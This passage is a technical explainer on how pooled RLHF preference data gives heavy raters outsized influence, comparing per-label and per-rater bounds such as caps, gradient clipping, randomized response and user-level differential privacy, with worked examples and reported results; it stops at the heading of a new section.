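# Limiting the influence of each label or of each rater in preference data

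## How pooled preference data gives some people more influence than others

Developers usually build a chatbot by first training a language model to predict text from a very large collection of documents, then adjusting it toward answers that people judge to be better. To collect these judgements, they typically have a person read a prompt and two responses to it, then mark the better response. Each recorded judgement is a label, and the person who supplies it is a rater. Collecting labels and using them to adjust the model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

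Preference labels come from professional annotators and from ordinary users. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, professional workforces produce the data for the most popular language models. ChatGPT also occasionally shows a user two answers to the same query and asks for a choice, and *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) studies such choices as a source of training data. In both groups, some people contribute more labels than others. An annotator who stays on a project for months will label many more comparisons than one who leaves after a day, and some users choose an answer every time they are asked while others ignore the request. A heavy rater is one who supplies far more labels than the typical rater in the same dataset.

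Raters who answer more comparisons have more influence, and this matters all the more because developers mostly discard the strength of each preference. Some interfaces let raters mark how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly reduce the answer to a binary signal before training. A rater who cares a great deal about a comparison then has no more influence on it than one who barely cares.

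### From labels to a reward model

The labels do not usually train the chatbot directly. They train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and the developers then tune the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a rater picks A is

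P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to both doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device".

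The mathematics is simplest when the score is linear. Let φ(A) be a list of numbers, called features, that describes response A and its prompt, and let θ be a list of weights of the same length, which training finds. The score is then φ(A)ᵀθ, the sum of the products of matching entries in the two lists. This form applies to language models because φ can be a pre-trained model with its last layer removed, in which case θ is the set of weights in that layer, as Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. Let x be the features of the chosen response minus those of the rejected one. The model then assigns probability σ(xᵀθ) to the rater's actual choice.

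Training looks for the θ that makes the observed choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log σ(xᵢᵀθ),

where the sum runs over all N labels. Many authors divide the sum by N, which leaves the best θ where it was. This is ordinary logistic regression, applied to differences in reward.

The sum runs over labels and ignores which rater supplied each one. This assumes that preferences are independent across pairs, with "no annotator effects", which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. If that were true, 550 labels from one person would be as informative as one label from each of 550 people, and there would be little reason to track who supplied each label. The guide adds that the model's assumptions often fail in practice.

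### What one label contributes, and what one rater contributes

Training changes θ in small steps. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves θ the opposite way, further when the gradient is longer. For a single label the loss is −log σ(xᵀθ). The derivative of log σ(z) is 1 − σ(z), and the derivative of xᵀθ with respect to θ is x, so the chain rule gives

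gradient of one label = −(1 − σ(xᵀθ)) x.

The factor 1 − σ(xᵀθ) is the prediction error, the probability the model gave to the response that the rater rejected. A label moves the model little if the model gave the chosen response 88%, for an error of 0.12, and a lot if it gave that response 12%, for an error of 0.88. Since the error is always between 0 and 1, the gradient is never longer than x. If no response has a feature list longer than some constant B, as Zhang and colleagues assume, then x is no longer than 2B. The usual loss therefore limits each label's gradient to a length of 2B, even without an added safeguard.

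Labels below this ceiling can still differ considerably in influence. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) found that, among comparisons on which a reward model was almost equally wrong, the gradient still grew with the distance between the two responses in the model's internal representation. Comparisons that test reasoning, where a correct solution and a faulty one can look nearly identical, produced the weakest updates. Rescaling each label's weight by that distance raised performance on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark by more than 5%. The ceiling is also less firm in practice than in the linear case, because developers often train the lower layers too. The features then change during training, and the gradient depends on how strongly they respond to changes in those layers' parameters.

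The loss does not limit a rater's total influence, because it does not restrict how many labels they can supply. A rater's contribution to a training step is the sum of the gradients of all their labels, which can be as long as m × 2B for m labels. If the rater has consistent taste, these gradients also tend to point in similar directions and add up, whereas the gradients of someone clicking at random would largely cancel.

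Suppose ten raters supply 1,000 labels, with one rater supplying 550 and the other nine supplying 50 each. Every label carries 0.1% of the weight in the loss, so the heavy rater carries 55%, more than the other nine combined. A contribution cap limits the number of labels from any one rater. With a cap of 50, the developer drops 500 of the heavy rater's labels, and each rater carries 10% of the weight in the 500 that remain.

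Suppose that every label compares the same long answer with the same short one, and that the reward model has a single feature, equal to 1 for the long answer and 0 for the short, with coefficient θ. The model then predicts that the long answer is preferred with probability σ(θ). The heavy rater, whose labels have a total weight of 550, always picks the long answer, and the other nine raters, whose labels have a combined weight of 450, always pick the short one. Without a cap, training converges where the gradients balance, at 550(1 − σ(θ)) = 450σ(θ). This gives σ(θ) = 0.55, so the reward model scores the long answer higher although nine of the ten raters chose the short one. The cap reduces the heavy rater's total weight to 50, so the balance becomes 50(1 − σ(θ)) = 450σ(θ), which gives σ(θ) = 0.10, and the short answer scores higher.

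| | No cap | Cap of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels in training | 1,000 | 500 |
| Weight of one label | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Weight of the heavy rater | 55% | 10% |
| Weight of each other rater | 5% | 10% |
| Fitted probability that a rater picks the long answer | 55% | 10% |

The disagreement here is as sharp as it can be. Had the heavy rater shared the others' taste, the cap would only have thrown away 500 useful labels. The imbalance, on the other hand, is mild beside some real collections of text: in the Enron company's emails, which researchers use to study privacy, the median sender accounts for 2 messages and the largest for 5,049, by the count of Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*

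Much of the theory of RLHF leaves out raters who label far more than others. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) models a dataset by drawing a rater uniformly at random for each comparison, which gives everyone the same expected number of labels. Zhang and colleagues assign every rater exactly m labels. These simplifications are reasonable for the questions those works address, but results that depend on them do not show what happens when one rater has eleven times as many labels as each of the others.

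### Clipping and differential privacy

A contribution cap acts on the dataset. Clipping acts during training, on gradients. The developer picks a maximum length C and replaces each gradient g by

g / max(1, ‖g‖ / C),

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to length 1 and keeps its direction, and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.

Clipping each label's gradient separately supports a per-label bound, which limits how much any single label can change the trained model. A per-rater bound limits the combined effect of all of one person's labels, so the developer has to combine that person's gradients before clipping. Chua and colleagues describe a method of this kind. At each step, the algorithm samples some users, averages the gradients of several records from each user, and clips each user's average.

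In the ten-rater example, if the algorithm averages each rater's gradients and clips the averages at C = 1, every rater contributes one gradient, and the fitted probability for the long answer is 10%, the same as under the cap. If it clips each label's gradient at C = 1 instead, the probability stays at 55%, because no gradient was longer than 1. Clipping labels more tightly gives the heavy rater even more influence. At C = 0.1, nearly all the gradients shrink to the same length, so training comes close to counting votes, 550 against 450. The probability for the long answer rises until the heavy rater's choices are so predictable that their gradients fall below the limit and balance the other raters' clipped gradients. This happens when 550(1 − σ(θ)) = 45, or at about 92%.

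Caps and clipping are techniques. Differential privacy is a guarantee that they can help to deliver. It concerns a randomised algorithm A, such as a training procedure with noise in it, and pairs of datasets D and D′ that count as neighbours. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

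Someone who sees only the trained model can then infer little about whether it came from D or D′. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, switching from one dataset to its neighbour can make an outcome at most about 11% more likely. With ε = 1, it can make an outcome up to about 2.7 times as likely. The bound also adds a small term, δ, which most practical methods need. Clipping alone does not meet the definition, so the usual training method clips the gradients and then adds random noise in proportion to C, enough to mask the largest contribution that clipping allows.

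Labels and raters enter the inequality only through the definition of neighbours. In item-level privacy, which Chua and colleagues call example-level, two datasets are neighbours if one results from adding or removing a single record. In user-level privacy, they are neighbours if one results from adding or removing everything that one person contributed. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also has definitions for each unit. In its *event-level privacy*, neighbours differ in one event, such as a single row of a table. In its *bounded differential privacy*, they differ in one person's data, with the size of the dataset held fixed. The fixed size matters because, as the doctoral thesis *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains, defining neighbours by exchanging one record for another protects only the record's value, while defining them by adding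 or removing a record also protects the fact that it was there.

Zhang and colleagues use a narrower definition of privacy for preference data, in which the prompts and responses are public and only the choices are private. Neighbouring datasets therefore differ only in one rater's labels. When each rater supplies a single label, this is the same as item-level protection of labels.

With the ten raters, item-level neighbours differ in one label out of 1,000, while user-level neighbours can differ in 550. Capping each rater at 50 labels reduces the user-level difference to at most 50 out of 500. The same ε is therefore a much stronger guarantee, and harder to achieve, when the unit is a person. A guarantee for single labels also covers all of a person's labels, but in a weaker form, by a rule called group privacy.

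### Why limit anyone's influence

Of the reasons to limit influence, privacy has the most developed mathematics. A choice between two responses can reveal something about the person who made it. Zhang and colleagues give the example of investment advisers who rate a model's recommendations, and whose labels may reveal their strategies, risk tolerance and financial goals. Several hundred labels from the same adviser could together form a profile, even though each one reveals little.

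Another reason is that a rater who wants the finished system to favour certain views can misreport their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proved that under one existing method a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's construction, the rater exaggerates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about, including the rater. All the raters supply the same number of labels, so a cap on labels per rater would not have prevented this, because a cap removes only the extra influence that comes from supplying more labels. The paper also showed that any method under which honesty is always a rater's best policy can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare, where k is the number of raters. The compromise it proposes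 estimates a reward for each rater separately and takes the median, which already treats the rater as the unit.

Fairness is another reason to limit individual influence, though whether it requires an equal say for each rater depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers tend to conflate. Raters who only extend the designers' judgement to new cases have no claim to an equal say, because the designers may overrule them at any time. When raters provide evidence about facts, the better informed should count for more. Raters can also represent the public, with some authority to decide how a system should behave, but that authority depends on their being a random or representative sample. A sample in which one member holds 55% of the weight seems unlikely to qualify. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) sets out related formal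 requirements that tie a group's influence on the result to its share of the population and limit what it can gain by manipulation. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, would have the weights of different groups decided democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice.

All of this assumes that the labels record preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that they always do, and argue that this question comes before how to combine them. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Giving careless answers equal weight would not obviously make anyone better represented.

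Developers and researchers have drawn three different conclusions. Some limit the influence of each label, as in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026), whose stated aim is to limit the influence of any single dialogue pair. Others limit the influence of each rater, by capping the number of labels per rater or clipping the combined gradient of a rater's labels, so that nobody gains unlimited influence by labelling more. Others instead weight raters by quality. Cai and Li, for example, estimate how attentively each user chooses and train only on the labels of attentive users.

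## The case for bounding each label

When a rater compares two responses, the choice may be the only private part. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summarisation dataset from OpenAI. The prompts are public Reddit posts and a language model wrote the summaries, so only the annotators' preferences could expose anyone. *PROPS* (Teku, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes doctors who rank diagnoses that a model generated from case reports. The reports are already published, but the rankings reveal how the doctors make clinical decisions.

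If the single judgement is what needs protection, limiting the influence of each label has practical advantages over limiting the influence of each rater. To cap or clip a rater's contribution, a developer has to keep a file of each person's judgements, which is the data that would do the most harm in a leak. A per-label bound doesn't need this file. Raters can also randomise their choices on their own devices, so that the developer receives only the randomised versions. The developer also keeps all the data, whereas the cap of 50 in the ten-rater example discarded half of it. If each person gives only one label, a per-label bound already protects everything they contributed, and a per-rater bound would add nothing.

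Bounding each label's influence has benefits beyond privacy. *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) explains that a differentially private method limits how much any single data point can change the result, which leaves little to gain from misreporting one. A mistaken or malicious label can therefore do only limited damage.

### Flipping labels at random

The simplest way to bound each label is randomized response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for sensitive survey questions. The rater picks a response, and a program keeps that choice with probability

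q = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise records the opposite. At ε = 1, it keeps 73.1% of choices and flips 26.9%. A recorded vote for the long answer is then 2.7 times as likely if the rater really chose the long answer as if the rater chose the short one. This ratio, q/(1 − q), always equals e^ε, so the method satisfies the definition of differential privacy with δ = 0.

Jiang and colleagues describe the guarantee as a limit on what an attacker can learn about a rater's choice. Even if the attacker knows the prompt and both responses and can analyse the trained model in any way, the odds they assign to that choice can change by a factor of at most e^ε. At ε = 1, an attacker who starts at 50% can end up no more than 73% sure.

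Flipping pulls the recorded votes toward an even split. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer the long answer. At ε = 1, the expected share of recorded votes for it is 0.70 × 0.731 + 0.30 × 0.269, or 59.2%. The developer knows the flip rate and can reverse the distortion:

(0.592 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) ≈ 0.70.

The correction recovers the right share on average, but it magnifies random error because it divides by 2q − 1, which is small when ε is small. The table shows the number of recorded labels, 1/(2q − 1)², needed to match the precision of one true label when opinion is evenly split.

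| ε | Choices kept | Choices flipped | Recorded labels worth one true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 47.5% | about 400 |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 16.7 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 4.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 11.9% | 1.7 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 1.1 |

A reward model needs the same correction inside its loss. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) first tries maximising the probability of the recorded labels, taking into account that some were flipped. Its error bound for this method holds only if ε is greater than 2BR, where B is the maximum length of a response's feature vector and R is the maximum length of the weight vector θ. With B = R = 1, that excludes every ε up to 2, the range where privacy is strongest. When ε is 2BR or less, the loss can lose the bowl shape that the proof depends on.

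They therefore designed another loss. If the model gives probability p to the recorded choice, the loss for that label is

−[q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

The second term compensates for the chance that the program flipped the label. Let P be the probability that the model gives to the rater's true choice. The program records that choice with probability q and the opposite with probability 1 − q, so the average of the expression in brackets is

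q[q log P − (1 − q) log(1 − P)] + (1 − q)[q log(1 − P) − (1 − q) log P] = (2q − 1) log P.

The terms in log(1 − P) cancel, leaving the ordinary log-likelihood of the true label multiplied by a constant that doesn't affect which θ is best. For every ε above zero, the developer can therefore train on flipped labels and, on average, minimise the same loss as with the true ones.

### How much accuracy the flips cost

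Chowdhury and colleagues proved that, with n labels and d features, the error of this estimator is at most of the order of

(e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1) × √(d/n).

The error here is roughly how far off the predicted difference in reward between two responses typically is, across the comparisons in the dataset. Without privacy it would be of the order of √(d/n), so privacy multiplies the error by the first factor, which is about 2.2 at ε = 1 and about 20 at ε = 0.1. The error still shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, as it does without privacy, so a developer can make up for the noise by collecting more labels.

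They also proved that no method can do much better if each label has to be private before it reaches the developer. The expected squared error of any such method is at least of the order of

d/n + d/((e^ε − 1)² n).

The square root of this expression depends on n, d and ε in the same way as the upper bound, but the two bounds differ by a factor that grows exponentially with BR. That factor is constant if the features and weights stay within fixed limits, but it could be large in practice. The paper leaves reducing it to future work.

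No ε-private way of randomising a preference label preserves more information than randomized response, which flips the label with a fixed probability, because the label has only two possible values. According to *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (2025), any ε-private method for such a label is equivalent to randomized response followed by a draw from one of two distributions, and the extra draw cannot add information. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) also analyses randomized response, including for a learner that receives labels one round at a time.

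Privacy reduces accuracy much less if the raters trust the developer with their true labels. The developer can then add noise just once, by adding a random linear term in θ to the loss before minimising it. Chowdhury and colleagues show that the extra error then shrinks in proportion to 1/(εn), compared with about 1/(ε√n) for randomized response when ε is small. With 10,000 labels, and ignoring constants and the number of features, the extra error is about a hundredth as large. In their simulations, with 1,000 to 10,000 synthetic labels, the non-private estimator was the most accurate, followed by the one that added noise once and then by randomized response.

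### Clipping each label's gradient

The other main technique is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), the clipping and noise described earlier. In its per-label form, the algorithm draws a random batch of examples at each step and clips each example's gradient separately. The developer then calculates the total privacy loss over all the steps. Unlike randomized response, DP-SGD protects the prompt and the responses as well as the choice.

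Wu, Inan and colleagues (2023), in *Privately Aligning Language Models with Reinforcement Learning*, made an early attempt to apply this to all of RLHF. They used DP-SGD in all three stages: fine-tuning a language model on example answers, training a reward model on preference labels, and tuning the language model to earn high rewards. Each stage used a separate part of the data, so the guarantee for the whole process was no weaker than that for a single stage.

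Making only the last stage private is not enough, even though that stage produces the finished model. A reward model trained without privacy depends on all the preference labels, and it affects every gradient in the last stage. The standard privacy calculation for DP-SGD would therefore no longer apply, because it assumes that each step uses only the examples in its own random batch.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 models, which were small even then. Their human-preference experiment trained the reward model on 179,000 comparisons of summaries. The largest GPT-2 model they tried reached an average reward of 1.14 at ε = 2, against 1.49 without privacy. The medium-sized model reached 0.92, against 1.76. The results did not improve steadily as ε rose, which they thought better tuning might explain. They showed that private RLHF was possible, but with considerably lower reward.

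Later results with a larger model were worse. Jiang and colleagues applied DP-SGD to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the preference labels, without a reward model. They used a model with 3 billion parameters and a weak privacy guarantee (ε = 16). Private training reduced the loss only from 0.693 to 0.688, while ordinary DPO reduced it to 0.62. The private model ranked 55% of test pairs as the human raters had, compared with 64% for the non-private model. Private training also took six times as long because DP-SGD handles each example's gradient separately.

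The trouble is that DP-SGD adds noise in every direction in which the model can change, even though a rater's choice affects the gradient in only one. In the linear reward model, the gradient is −(1 − P)x if the label is as recorded and Px if it is reversed. Both lie along the line through x, which depends only on the text. Jiang and colleagues show that the same holds for DPO, however complicated the language model, and their method, PrivDPO, adds noise only along that line. It replaces the prediction error ψ by

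- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability q
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1 − q.

The average is ψ, so on average the model receives the correct update. PrivDPO produces algebraically the same gradients as flipping the label and applying the correction of Chowdhury and colleagues, divided by 2q − 1. Jiang and colleagues compare PrivDPO with a version of randomized response that has no correction, so their experiments show how much the correction helps in a language model.

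On a dataset of conversations from Anthropic, with ε = 1, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters ranked 62.7% of test pairs correctly after training on uncorrected flips, 64.9% with the correction, and 66.2% without privacy. The corresponding figures for a Qwen model of the same size were 60.3%, 63.6% and 64.8%. Compared with training without privacy, the corrected per-label method lowered accuracy by little more than a percentage point on these two models, far less than DP-SGD did at ε = 16. At ε = 0.5, the correction raised the Qwen model's accuracy only from 58.6% to 59.4%, which is within the variation of about one point that the researchers saw between training runs.

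In *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, Qi, Wang and Wang (2026) also found that randomized response did better than DP-SGD at most privacy levels. They trained models with 8 and 9 billion parameters to predict answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and social norms. For a question with K possible answers, randomized response keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1) and otherwise replaces it with one of the others at random.

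The error fell quickly as ε rose toward 10, then levelled off near the non-private result. But with four possible answers and ε = 9, the program would change fewer than one of the 1,500 training labels on average, and an attacker's odds could change by a factor of about 8,000. The near-perfect accuracy at that level is therefore weak evidence of how much meaningful privacy would reduce accuracy.

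### Getting more from the same labels

Randomized response treats each label as if nothing were known about it in advance. Teku and colleagues use what the model has already learned to correct some of the flips. Their method, PROPS, works in stages, and the simplest version has two:

1. Divide the data into two halves and apply randomized response to the labels in the first. Train a model on them.
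2. Have that model predict the preferences in the second half. Apply randomized response to the human labels there as well, and combine each flipped label with the model's prediction to estimate the true choice. Train the final model on these estimates.

When the randomized label and the model's prediction disagree, the better estimate comes from whichever source is wrong less often. At ε = 0.1, randomized response flips 47.5% of labels, so a model that is right 53% of the time is more reliable than the recorded label. This explains why the method helps most when privacy is strict. The second stage does not weaken the privacy guarantee, because the first model was trained only on randomized labels and each human label goes through randomized response once.

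Teku and colleagues report that, at ε = 0.1, responses from a model trained with PROPS won up to 2.5 times as often as those from a model trained with randomized response alone, and up to three times as often as those from one trained with DP-SGD. These are the best results across three datasets, and the models had about a billion parameters or fewer. However, the more the second stage relies on the model's predictions, the less the final model reflects the choices of the raters in the second half, especially where they disagree with the raters in the first.

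*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, from March 2026, presents a method that protects the prompt, both responses and the choice as one record, because the choice isn't the only sensitive part. In its example, a 35-year-old software engineer asks a chatbot about changing medication for early-onset Parkinson's disease, a question that reveals much more than the user's preference between two answers.

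It does this by applying DP-SGD only to the reward model, where training adjusts a single linear layer on top of a fixed language model. As in the linear model described earlier, each record's gradient then has a known maximum length, so the developer can set C to that length and clipping doesn't change any gradient. The gradients for training the chatbot itself have no such maximum, and can become arbitrarily long when it gives a response a very low probability.

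The chatbot needs no further training. It writes N responses to each prompt, and the private reward model picks the best. This step doesn't use the preference data again, so it causes no further privacy loss. But the reward model can only choose among the responses the chatbot writes. In one test, a user asked for a chief executive's phone number. The method returned an invented number with two or four candidates and a refusal with eight or more.

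The paper also bounds how far the resulting policy can fall short of the best one. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most of the order of

ηd/n + ηd/(n²ε²),

where η controls how far the policy may depart from the original chatbot. The second term is the cost of privacy, and it outweighs the first only when n is smaller than about 1/ε². At ε = 0.5, that is just four records. Although the formula ignores constants, it suggests that privacy should cost very little in a dataset of realistic size.

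The experiment is consistent with this. After training on 32,000 pairs from the Anthropic dataset, the private reward model ranked 58.9% of test pairs correctly at ε = 0.5 and 59.7% at ε = 2. The paper attributes the small difference to the fixed language model, which limits how much the single layer can learn even with less noise. Methods that trained the chatbot privately scored between 51.9% and 53.0%, barely better than guessing. The comparison is not exact, because the reward model ranked responses by their scores, while the chatbots ranked them by the total probability they assigned to them, which tends to favour shorter responses.

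### Whether each person gives only one label

All these methods give exact protection to a person who contributes one label or record. Chowdhury and colleagues write about protecting individual labelers, but they define neighbouring datasets as differing in the label of a single sample. Protecting a label and protecting a labeler are equivalent only if nobody gives more than one label. Jiang and colleagues likewise define neighbouring datasets as differing in one reversed preference.

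Wu and colleagues come closer to stating the assumption. They suppose that each user contributes to at most one of their three datasets, and treat this as equivalent to neighbouring datasets differing by a single sample. But a user could supply hundreds of samples to the same dataset. Wu and colleagues mention that their framework could also handle users who appear in all three datasets, with a different privacy calculation, but that would not address users who supply several samples to one dataset.

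The 2026 paper on decoupled reward modelling has the same gap, and it matters more there. The paper protects the whole record on the grounds that the chatbot's user is the person at risk. But neighbouring datasets differ in only one record, so a patient who discussed the same illness in 20 recorded conversations would have full protection for each conversation but not for all 20 together.

Teku and colleagues distinguish preference-level privacy from labeler-level privacy, and state that if a person gives k labels, each with a guarantee of ε, the guarantee for that person is kε. They therefore recommend keeping ε small, and note that more advanced calculations can give a tighter figure. Qi and colleagues give the same rule for a survey respondent who answers several questions, but argue that the difference matters less in practice because the records contain no identities. They leave the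 question to future work.

Removing names is weak protection, however. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that attackers can use outside information to link anonymous records back to people, and differential privacy is valuable because it holds up against such information. Anonymity also does nothing to reduce a heavy rater's influence on the model, since 550 labels have the same effect on training with or without a name attached. Zhang and colleagues, who favour bounding each rater, accept that randomized response is close to optimal when everyone gives one label. But they show that if the guarantee has to cover the whole person, the method becomes less accurate as each person gives more labels.

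## The case for bounding each rater

Privacy, fairness and honesty concern people rather than individual labels, and one person can supply any number of labels. As Chua and colleagues point out, a guarantee for each label therefore protects people unequally. It gives the least protection to heavy raters, whose labels reveal the most about them.

Private facts also tend to recur across a person's records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide to generating private synthetic data, describes a bank customer whose chats with an assistant keep mentioning the same account number. Protecting one chat does little good if the others contain the number too. A rater's politics or taste for risk can recur across preference labels in the same way. Ponomareva and colleagues conclude that protecting single records means little in most real applications, and they recommend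 protecting whole users or larger groups where possible. Amin, Kulesza and Vassilvitskii (2024) add in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* that a developer who protects a smaller unit can still call the guarantee differential privacy, although using that name doesn't change what happens to people.

The same reasoning applies to manipulation. Someone who wants to steer a model has no reason to stop after one false label, so limiting the effect of a single label does little to deter them. The limit that matters is on how far they can move the model by misreporting on every comparison they see.

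A per-rater bound limits each person's influence but does not equalize it. Someone who supplies one label may still have far less influence than the bound allows. The bound also has a drawback. According to Ganesh and Charles (2025), in *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy*, learning with a privacy guarantee for each user is strictly harder than learning with one for each example, and requires considerably more noise.

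### Capping labels or clipping averages

Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy*, describe two ways to adapt DP-SGD, the method that clips gradients and adds noise. One is example-level sampling, which combines a contribution cap with per-label clipping:

1. Keep at most k labels from each rater, chosen at random, and drop the rest.
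2. At each training step, include each remaining label in the batch with probability p.
3. Compute the gradient of each label in the batch and clip it to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add noise in proportion to C, divide by the expected batch size, and update the model.

If all k of a rater's labels land in the same batch, they can change the sum by as much as kC. That seldom happens. With k = 50 and p = 1%, a batch contains, on average, half a label from each rater. Charles and colleagues calculate the necessary noise from the probability of each possible number of a rater's labels in the batch, so that the guarantee covers all of a rater's labels together.

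The other method, user-level sampling, selects people instead of labels:

1. At each training step, include each rater with probability q.
2. Draw up to k labels at random from each selected rater and average their gradients.
3. Clip each rater's average to length C.
4. Add up the clipped averages, add noise in proportion to C, divide by the expected number of selected raters, and update the model.

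With this method, a rater can change the sum by at most C, however many labels they supplied. The method also doesn't have to discard any labels permanently. A rater with 550 labels contributes a new selection of 50 each time, so the model can learn from all of them over a long training run. Example-level sampling discards the other 500 before training starts.

Example-level sampling is easier to set up. After applying the cap, a developer can use existing software because the training code doesn't need rater identifiers. User-level sampling requires the developer to carry those identifiers through the data pipeline and to change both the sampling and the clipping. Ponomareva and colleagues note that none of the well-known libraries for private training offers user-level sampling ready-made.

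The order of the operations matters as much as the value of C. Suppose that C = 1 and that a rater has 100 labels in a batch, all with the same gradient of length 1. Per-label clipping leaves the gradients unchanged, so they add up to length 100. Per-rater clipping averages them first, so their total contribution has length 1.

Now suppose the 100 gradients point in unrelated directions, each at right angles to the others. By Pythagoras's theorem, their sum has length √100, or 10, and their average has length 0.1. The average is already below the limit, so clipping leaves the rater's contribution at 0.1. If a developer added the gradients instead of averaging them, clipping would reduce the sum from 10 to 1.

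| The rater's 100 gradients | Clip each, then add | Average, then clip | Add, then clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| In unrelated directions | 10 | 0.1 | 1 |

Clipping the sum gives both raters the same influence. Clipping the average gives more influence to the rater whose labels all push the model in the same direction. It also gives a rater with a single label, whose gradient keeps its full length of 1, ten times the influence of the rater with 100 varied labels. This happens because averaging gives equal weight to each rater's average loss, and the varied rater's average loss hardly changes in any one direction.

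These differences also affect how much noise the developer must add. Charles and colleagues observe that the average of a rater's k gradients is never longer than the longest of them, and that in the most varied case it is shorter by a factor of √k. If all the raters were like the varied rater, the developer could lower the bound C from 1 to 0.1 without shortening anyone's average, and add a tenth as much noise. Averaging would not allow this reduction if each rater's gradients all pointed the same way.

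### Weighting raters up to a ceiling

Dropping a heavy rater's extra labels is a blunt way to limit influence. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, let each user's weight grow with the amount of data, but only up to a point. A user with n examples has weight

w = min(n/ŵ, 1),

where the developer chooses ŵ. With ŵ = 100, a user with 50 examples has weight 0.5, and anyone with 100 or more has weight 1.

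They designed the method for phone keyboards that predict the next word. Each phone receives the current model, trains it for several steps on its owner's text, and returns the difference between the new parameters and the old ones. This difference, Δ, combines everything the user contributed. The phone clips it to length C, and the server computes

(the sum of wΔ over the sampled users) / (qW),

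where q is the probability of sampling each user and W is the sum of all users' weights. Since no weight exceeds 1, one user can change the result by at most C/(qW). The server adds noise in proportion to this amount.

The value of ŵ sets the weighting anywhere from equal weight for each rater to equal weight for each label. The table applies the formula to the ten-rater example, in which one rater has 550 labels and nine have 50 each. The last column compares the noise needed for the same privacy, with C and q unchanged.

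| ŵ | Weight of the heavy rater | Weight of each other rater | Heavy rater's share | Relative noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 10% | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 18% | 1.8 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.25 | 31% | 3.1 |
| 550 | 1 | 0.09 | 55% | 5.5 |

At ŵ = 50, the heavy rater has the same share as under a cap of 50, but all 550 of their labels help determine their update. At ŵ = 550, their share is the same as with no limit. The noise rises with that share because it must be large enough to hide the most influential rater, and the other raters now carry less weight.

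McMahan and colleagues prepared a dataset of 763,430 Reddit users with exactly 1,600 tokens (words or symbols) each, so every weight was 1 and their experiment did not test the weighting. It did show that a model can keep its accuracy under a per-rater guarantee if each round includes enough users. With 100 users in each round and C = 20, one user could shift the average by 0.2, and noise on that scale destroyed the model's accuracy. With 5,000 users and C = 15, the largest shift was 0.003. The researchers estimated that the private model would predict the next word correctly 17.5% of the time, at ε = 4.6, compared with 17.6% without privacy. Training required about 60 times as much computation.

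The model had only 1.35 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, but the same arithmetic applies to models of any size. Averaging makes the noise negligible only if many people contribute, and more labels from the same people don't help in the same way. Ponomareva and colleagues put the usual minimum for privately fine-tuning a large language model at tens of thousands of users or other protected units. A workforce of a few hundred annotators would fall far short of that, even with millions of labels. Caps and clipping can still limit the influence of such raters, but the noise needed for a formal privacy guarantee may be too great for the model to be useful.

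### Fitting one model per rater

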